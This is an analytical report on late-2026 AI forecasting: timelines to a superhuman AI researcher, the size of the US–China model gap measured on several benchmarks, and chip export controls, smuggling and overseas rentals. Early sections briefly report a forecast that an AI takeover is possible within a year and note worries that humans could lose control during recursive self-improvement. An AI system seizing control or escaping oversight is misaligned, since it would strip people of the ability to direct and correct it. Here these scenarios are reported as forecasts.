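The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. The group had since moved its forecasts later, but on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, it moved them earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much.

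They calculate from METR's figures that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their old scenario. They say the METR report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Their forecast is therefore not independent of METR's report, and it is probably wrong too if METR has misread Anthropic's data.

Zvi is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline, but he would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it appeared by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

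All of these forecasts are about when a capability will exist inside a company. Forecasters focus on this date because they think humans could lose control of events well before any effect appears in economic statistics. The date also matters for the rivalry with China. The AI Futures Project expects an American lead if the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if they come in the 2030s.

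### Reasons to expect it later

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have extrapolated from the wrong data. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and most real work is messier. He compares the METR curve and the *AI 2027* scenario with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models do far worse on real tasks. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either curve implies.

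Naam is right about the size of the gap. OpenAI's October figures suggest an even chance of success at tasks that take perhaps two and a half hours, and METR's work week is about 16 times as long. But that is only four doublings, which would take a little over 14 months at 3.6 months each. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, Naam's correction would move a forecast from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, a much shorter delay than the decade Ding has in mind.

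So it matters whether the gap is growing, and OpenAI's table doesn't settle this. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%), so the task length they could handle at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. Growth is slower under Naam's stricter standard of 80% success, which is arguably the better standard for work that nobody will check.

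These numbers may understate how hard it is to automate judgement. Many forecasters regard "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas, as the main thing that human researchers still contribute. There is no obvious way to train it by trial and error, because it can take years to learn whether a research direction is good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom Newsroom America quotes, was not surprised that METR's models failed at open-ended tasks. If taste does not improve along with coding, AI companies will have very fast assistants but still need people to direct them.

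Computing power could also hold progress back, since AI researchers, like human ones, need chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in the pool of research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best human, and found that progress would be only 25 times faster. At that rate, two years of progress would still take about a month, although sceptics can cite the result as evidence that intelligence alone is not enough.

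### Is AGI always two years away?

Ding writes in ChinAI that he has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has constantly heard that AGI is two years away. He compares AGI to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away". He doesn't say who made these forecasts or when, so readers can't check them. Amodei's forecasts do have dates, and the one from January 2026 appeared in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes.

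| Date | Forecast | What the best models could do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026–2027 | New reasoning models did well at maths and coding contests |
| January 2026 | AI "more capable than everyone", perhaps in one to two years | Coding agents were rapidly becoming useful and popular |
| May 2026 | Transformative AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028 | Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks |

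In January 2025, Amodei's window ran from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. A year later, it ran from January 2027 to January 2028. The early end was now a year later, while the late end had hardly moved. Anthropic's May paper is vaguer. It describes 2028 as a time "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived", which could mean that they arrive in 2027 or during 2028. The late end has therefore slipped by at most a year, if at all.

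Ding asks why "we" went "from 2026 to 2028". That is unfair, because he compares the earliest year in one forecast with the latest year in the other. But it is understandable that he thought the forecast had slipped. In covering the January 2026 essay, Semafor wrote that world-transforming AI "could be two years away", and Amodei had written much the same the previous January.

The definition also changed. "More capable than everyone" is a higher bar than "smarter than almost all humans". In the May paper's good scenario, the country of geniuses is already a reality in finance and healthcare in 2028, so Anthropic is now forecasting the widespread use of such AI as well as its existence. Because Anthropic has changed both the date and what it is forecasting, it is hard for anyone to say that it was wrong.

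Still, the original forecast runs until 31 December 2027, so it has not failed yet. 2026, the first half of that period, is almost over without AI of the kind Amodei described. A model smarter than almost all humans at almost all things ought to be able to design a useful test for METR, and none has. Ding's charge also implies that the goal stays equally far away, but it has come closer. In August 2025, according to Greenblatt, no model had yet reached a horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. Fifteen months later, the horizon was about a work week.

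Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but concluded that August that it had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's estimate was well above that. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of progress as fast as this year's at only about 4%.

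Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. With such a system, a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again. In November, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

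The forecast date has moved closer, rather than always staying two years away. That is also a reason for caution, because if one report can shift a forecast by three years, the next could shift it back. The errors so far show that these forecasters could be wrong by several years in either direction, and both Anthropic's deadline and Ding's ridicule leave little room for that uncertainty.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

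METR or a similar organization will probably repeat the measurement at Anthropic, and the size of the speed-up will be the most useful result. If it rises from twofold to fourfold or more during 2027, AI progress is speeding up further AI progress, and the short forecasts are roughly on track. If it stays near twofold, AI is a very good research tool, but Anthropic's deadline is much less plausible. The estimate would be more convincing with fewer redactions and with similar figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

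A time horizon of ten work weeks in late 2027 would only continue the present trend on checkable tasks. It would be better evidence that transformative AI is near if METR's staff wanted to use tests designed by AI, or if agents at OpenAI reliably finished a full day's research work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so that would be a convenient time for outsiders to ask whether people there still choose the experiments.

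Ding's forecast is harder to test, because he expects effects in the late 2030s and so predicts very little for 2028. But Anthropic's good scenario includes "unprecedented economic growth" in that year. If AI has automated most AI research by then and the American economy is still growing at its usual rate, Anthropic will have been right about when the technology would exist and Ding about how long it takes to affect the economy. If growth has jumped, Ding will have been wrong by about a decade.

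A deliberate slowdown would spoil most of these tests, since forecasters could blame it for any missed date. As a partial remedy, OpenAI has published figures on how much better its models have become at predicting text during pre-training, and has asked other companies to do the same. Such figures would at least show whether progress slowed before or after the companies agreed to slow it.

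## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Between June and November 2026, the lowest published estimate of the American lead in AI was 3% and the highest was nine months. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

### Three ways to state the gap

The usual measure of the gap is how many months ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now, which can be calculated from test scores and release dates. A second measure is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. This is a forecast, because it depends on how fast Chinese models improve. A third is the percentage difference in test scores.

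These can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models always match American ones from six months earlier, on a test with a maximum score of 100:

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Backward gap | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 60 | 6 months | 25% |
| July | 95 | 80 | 6 months | 16% |
| Next January | 98 | 95 | 6 months | 3% |

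The percentage falls from 25 to 3 although China is as far behind in time as before, because American scores have almost no room to rise. Suppose that in the second January an American company also releases a model with abilities that this test doesn't cover, and that Chinese companies will need a year to match it. The forward gap doubles to twelve months just as the percentage reaches a record low. The backward gap doesn't change that day, because it depends only on when American models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached.

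### Epoch's seven months and four months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which compares models that took different tests. A plain average would understate the capability of a model that took only hard tests, so Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and how steeply scores on it rise with capability, and gives each model the score that best predicts all its results. In the standard version of this method, a model's expected result on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and s is the steepness. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

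Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and measured the time since the best American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, so the average does not cover 2026.

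Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). Among the most capable models, the split between open and closed is nearly the same as the split between Chinese and American.

Those two numbers don't seem to fit together. By Epoch's estimates, the best models have recently gained 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point difference implies a gap of about 6.4 to 6.9 months, while Epoch's matching by date gives four months.

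Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Gemini 3 Pro is probably better, but the margins of error are several points wide, so the rule may well treat the two as equal. Epoch would then count the gap from the release of a later American model.

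When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the gap grew to six months. The remaining difference of a few weeks is well within the error, since a gap of 7 to 11 points could mean anything from five and a half to nine and a half months. Converting points to months also assumes smooth progress, whereas progress comes in jumps as new models are released. For most purposes six months is a better summary than four, which is closer to the smallest gap consistent with the data.

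### One model on two indexes

The choice of tests can matter even more than the matching rule. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tests were about vision or agent work. None covered hacking, biology, very long texts or serious mathematics.

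The blogger then measured K3's lag on the ECI, using a preliminary score they calculated from a handful of tests, and on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

| | Artificial Analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Backward gap, from the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Backward gap, from fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| If the trends continue | Chinese models lead in late 2027 | Chinese models never catch up |

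Agent work and short programming jobs make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at them. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The first index may be a sensible guide for a company that wants an affordable coding assistant, but the second is better for judging who is closer to transformative AI, because it gives more weight to solving hard problems.

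K3 also shows how far the backward and forward gaps can differ. scaling01 put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, at about 161 on the ECI, more than five points above K3. If Chinese models as a whole stayed on trend, one would reach 161 in March 2027, a forward gap of 11 months. If Moonshot stayed on its own steeper trend, it would reach that score in late December 2026, a gap of 8.6 months. K3's backward gap was about five months, while the forward gap for Chinese developers was perhaps nine to eleven months. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward gap because K3 scored well below it.

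### Tests that developers have not seen

Developers can train a model for well-known tests, so results on private ones are especially useful. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has such a test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
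|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs | No | 42 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faulty code | Yes | 75 | 87 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | Yes | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school mathematics contest | Yes | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The models all get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it can't distinguish between them. They can still improve on SWE-Bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by only 6 points, compared with 36 on PortBench. Z.ai described its model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Epoch AI has found that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones.

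PortBench is only one test, and outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. Even so, it found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

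Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

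The headline range understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. But a full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

### Kimi K3 and the jump in hacking ability

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as "significantly below" the best recent models. On ExploitBench, in which models build attacks on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).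 The most serious kind of attack is to run arbitrary code on the target, which K3 did in none of the 41 cases and the best American models did in about 20. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The institutes did not convert these results into months, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations did. He estimated a gap of about six months in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. That looks slightly high for a backward gap, because K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged as good at hacking as a model from February, five months before K3.

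K3 was only five months behind its American rivals but far less capable, failing at a task they manage half the time, because American models had improved suddenly in April. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. UK AISI warned that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months could not predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

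Hacking tests may also become a worse measure of general ability. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. If the limits work, K3.1 Pro will look weaker on hacking tests than on others.

### Percentages and a changing index

According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's latest figure was around 3%, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

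Chinese models improved, but the percentages are a poor measure of how much of the lead remains. The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was still several times larger. As the invented test above shows, a percentage gap can also shrink simply because the leader is nearing the maximum score. Readers could convert the gap into months only if Bloomberg also published how fast American scores had been rising on the same tests.

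China Daily is state-owned, but it quotes Chinese experts who disagree about the size of the gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu's assessment fits the test results better.

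The Artificial Analysis scores changed even more abruptly. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). About a month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) put K3.1 Pro at 47 points, 28% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which had 65. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

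K3.1 Pro had not got worse, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests, including one of how often a model invents facts, on which Chinese models did worse. American companies had also released better models. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed. A fair comparison would need the October models' scores on the November version of the index.

### Models held back before release

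All the backward gaps above run from one public release to another. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is longer than the measured one by the difference between the two delays. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released five months earlier. If the American company held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for one, China reached that level seven months after the United States.

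Some evidence suggests that American companies delay releasing finished models. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and METR found three finished but unreleased models at Anthropic in the autumn. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the gap. But nobody has comparable information about Chinese companies, so it is unknown how much these delays change the gap.

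The correction is useful for studying recursive self-improvement, which starts when a company's own researchers can use a model. The completion date is what matters there. Hospitals and banks can't use a model before its release, so the uncorrected figure is the right one for studying adoption.

### The level and the trend in late 2026

A trend is easiest to see when the same organisation has measured the gap more than once:

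| Organisation | What it compared | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months (average, January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (average, January to May 2026) |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (models from April and June 2026) |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |

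Epoch's figures suggest that the gap has widened slightly and the others that it has narrowed, but none of the changes is large. Epoch's earlier average also includes strong open models from Meta, an American company, and each of CAISI's figures depends on a single Chinese model. China caught up a good deal after May 2024, when it trailed by 14 months, but since 2025 the gap in general ability has stayed at around half a year, without a clear trend.

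The autumn figures do not change this much. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open models. The "up to nine months" in its headline is a forecast of how far the gap could grow if tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation slow Chinese developers. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, so the forecast may come true, but nobody has yet measured a gap of nine months.

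The best single estimate of the gap in general ability in late 2026 is therefore about six months, though anything from four to eight is plausible. That agrees with Anthropic's "at least several months". The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's good scenario would be two to four times the present one.

The difference in what the models can do can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. With time horizons doubling about every four months, a model six months behind can manage tasks only about a third as long. If recursive self-improvement speeds up American progress, a six-month gap will mean a much larger difference in capability. The first good check will be when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on the ECI. scaling01's 90% range for that date ends in June 2027, and if no Chinese model has done it by then, the United States will have pulled further ahead than the trends of summer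 2026 implied.

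## The gap in chips and the ways around export controls

Chinese developers have stayed about six months behind their American rivals despite having far less computing power. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from fivefold to more than thirtyfold, but most are compatible because they measure different things. Chinese developers have access to more chips than the export controls were meant to allow because of smuggling, rented data centres abroad and reversals in US policy.

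### What the controls cover

Some of the controls stop China from buying advanced AI chips, and others stop it from making them. As McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the United States banned sales to China in October 2022 of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. It also restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines and bars Chinese designers from having AI chips made in foreign factories, such as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data.

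The rules on buying chips have changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within US export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, which froze sales. It relented in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit China to half as many chips of a given type as American customers receive.

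Nearly 900,000 AI chips were approved for sale to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in a November 2026 Reuters headline listed on the Council on Foreign Relations website. The chips may not all have arrived, and some may be weaker than the H200. If they were all H200s and all arrived, they would add about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes this year.

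Until November 2026, the controls applied to the export of chips and mostly did not cover who used them. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could rent the same one in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed, which is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew that it would provide this much computing power to Chinese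 companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The United States has no direct authority over a Malaysian company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, but it can block the company's next shipment of chips. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

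A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips in each of many unconnected data centres. That would be enough to serve users or run small experiments, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and under the rule, chips at linked sites count towards a single total.

### Five-fold, 11-fold or 31-fold

Anthropic's best-known figures are that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These match McGuire's high case, which assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his central estimate. In his central case the shares are under 3% and 1%, so Anthropic, to its credit, used the numbers more favourable to Huawei.

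Epoch AI reached a similar result with newer data. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same theoretical processing power. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The real gap is probably larger, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

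Both estimates compare what two companies make in one year. They don't compare Chinese developers with American ones, since Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and some of Nvidia's output goes to the rest of the world. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, instead estimated how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026. With no American exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. One policy decision could change the estimate roughly eightfold, which is more than the difference between most of the experts' estimates.

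The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's stock of advanced AI chips and China had 15%, including smuggled ones, a ratio of five to one. The stock includes chips bought in earlier years, so it changes more slowly than annual production. China's share has probably fallen since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that it was about 9% at the end of 2025, although the two groups may not have counted the same chips.

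| Source | What it counts | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Stock of advanced chips in each country, 2024 | 5 times |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Computing power available to each country's AI sector, if controls tighten | 11 times |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | about 25 times |
| McGuire, high case | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 and 2027 | 25, then 50 times |
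| Institute for Progress | Computing power acquired in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 31 times |

People also cite a gap of roughly 16-fold between the top laboratories. This figure compares individual companies, so it is compatible with a fivefold gap between the countries. According to the AI Futures Project, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced chips and DeepSeek barely 1%, so Google had some 15 times as many. OpenAI, with 5–10%, had five to ten times as many as DeepSeek. But Google also uses its chips for search and video, and a government could pool its companies' chips for a single project. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would do this and found that the leading American company would then have at most twice as much computing power as the Chinese project.

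This is also why the controls haven't stopped China from producing good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls can limit a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A country with a tenth of the chips can still concentrate them on one excellent model. The number of months of lead that a given chip ratio gives the United States depends on how much Chinese developers can borrow from American ones, which the next section covers.

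Export controls don't explain the whole ratio either. The AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that sanctions made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, while those companies spent only a quarter as much on chips as American ones. On those numbers, lower spending matters more than higher prices. Chan blames limited capital as well as the controls. McGuire disagrees and argues that Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because few good chips are available to them. Both are probably partly right, and actual spending doesn't show how much companies would have spent if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

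### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from court documents and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 were diverted. It raised this figure, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and lowered it to account for allegations that may be false. It then combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells.

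In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment specifically traces $510 million of servers to China and alleges that most of what the front company ordered for the defendants ended up there. The Hao Global case is smaller but better established, because it ended in a plea deal, according to which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed of Singapore had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, which is suspicious but doesn't show where they went.

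Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and Hao Global for less than 1%, so most of the evidence for large-scale smuggling had not been tested in court when Epoch AI published in April 2026. Even so, Amodei's January 2025 guess that smugglers could bring in tens of thousands of chips now looks too low, since Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000.

### Rented data centres

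Smuggling estimates exclude rented chips because those chips stay abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta without importing any. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a partner in California, and an Indonesian company operated them. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. Under the November rule, the arrangement would need a licence because the chips have roughly seven times the processing power that the threshold allows. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

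Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is about as much as smugglers had brought into China, and the high end is several times all the computing power in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including rented chips, at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If that is right, the upper bound for rentals is far too high.

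### Chipmaking equipment

The controls on chipmaking machines depend on who buys them. If a company listed under US export controls opens a new factory under another name, the factory may be able to buy what its parent can't. SemiAnalysis' industry analysis *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei is building its own factories and that not all of them are under export controls. It describes a gap in the rules, and nobody has been charged over it. The US government had written a rule to cover the affiliates of listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended.

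China has also obtained finished parts instead of the machines to make them. Analysts who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC had officially made such processors for another Chinese company, Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman estimate that over two million reached Huawei's shell companies, while McGuire estimates nearly three million. The parts found in Huawei's chip are physical evidence that the controls failed, but not necessarily that TSMC broke the law. TSMC was under investigation in July 2025 and maintained that it had complied.

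### Has the rental rule delayed Chinese models?

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Citing Reuters, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* links the delay to reduced access to chips. But the Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, attributes the delay so far partly to American companies' defences against distillation. The rental rule had been in force for only a week, and existing arrangements could continue until February, so the rule probably didn't cause much of the delay.

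One unnamed source in the report said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another expected Moonshot's Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so K4 would arrive about half a year later than that six-month schedule implies. The company expects a year or more between major models if it loses all foreign computing power. These sources seem to know the companies well, but Chinese developers have a reason to exaggerate the damage while Washington is taking comments on the rule.

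There is better evidence that the rental market has changed. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which implies that customers are leaving.

The effect will vary by company. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than developers that mix Nvidia and Chinese chips do. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. The rule applies there too, but the bureau will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve some rentals.

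### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, and Huawei struggled to find customers. In May 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share at 50%. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. McGuire had called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate.

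SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Developers are also learning to use Chinese chips. Cunningham reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. As of mid-2025, Huawei's own published training runs had used only several thousand.

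Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls. That shows China would have tried to build its own chip industry anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder and brought its chipmakers more customers.

Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the smallest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and China can't buy them, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with about 90% of TSMC's.

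Memory is an even tighter limit for now. This is how Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026:

| Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| HBM stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

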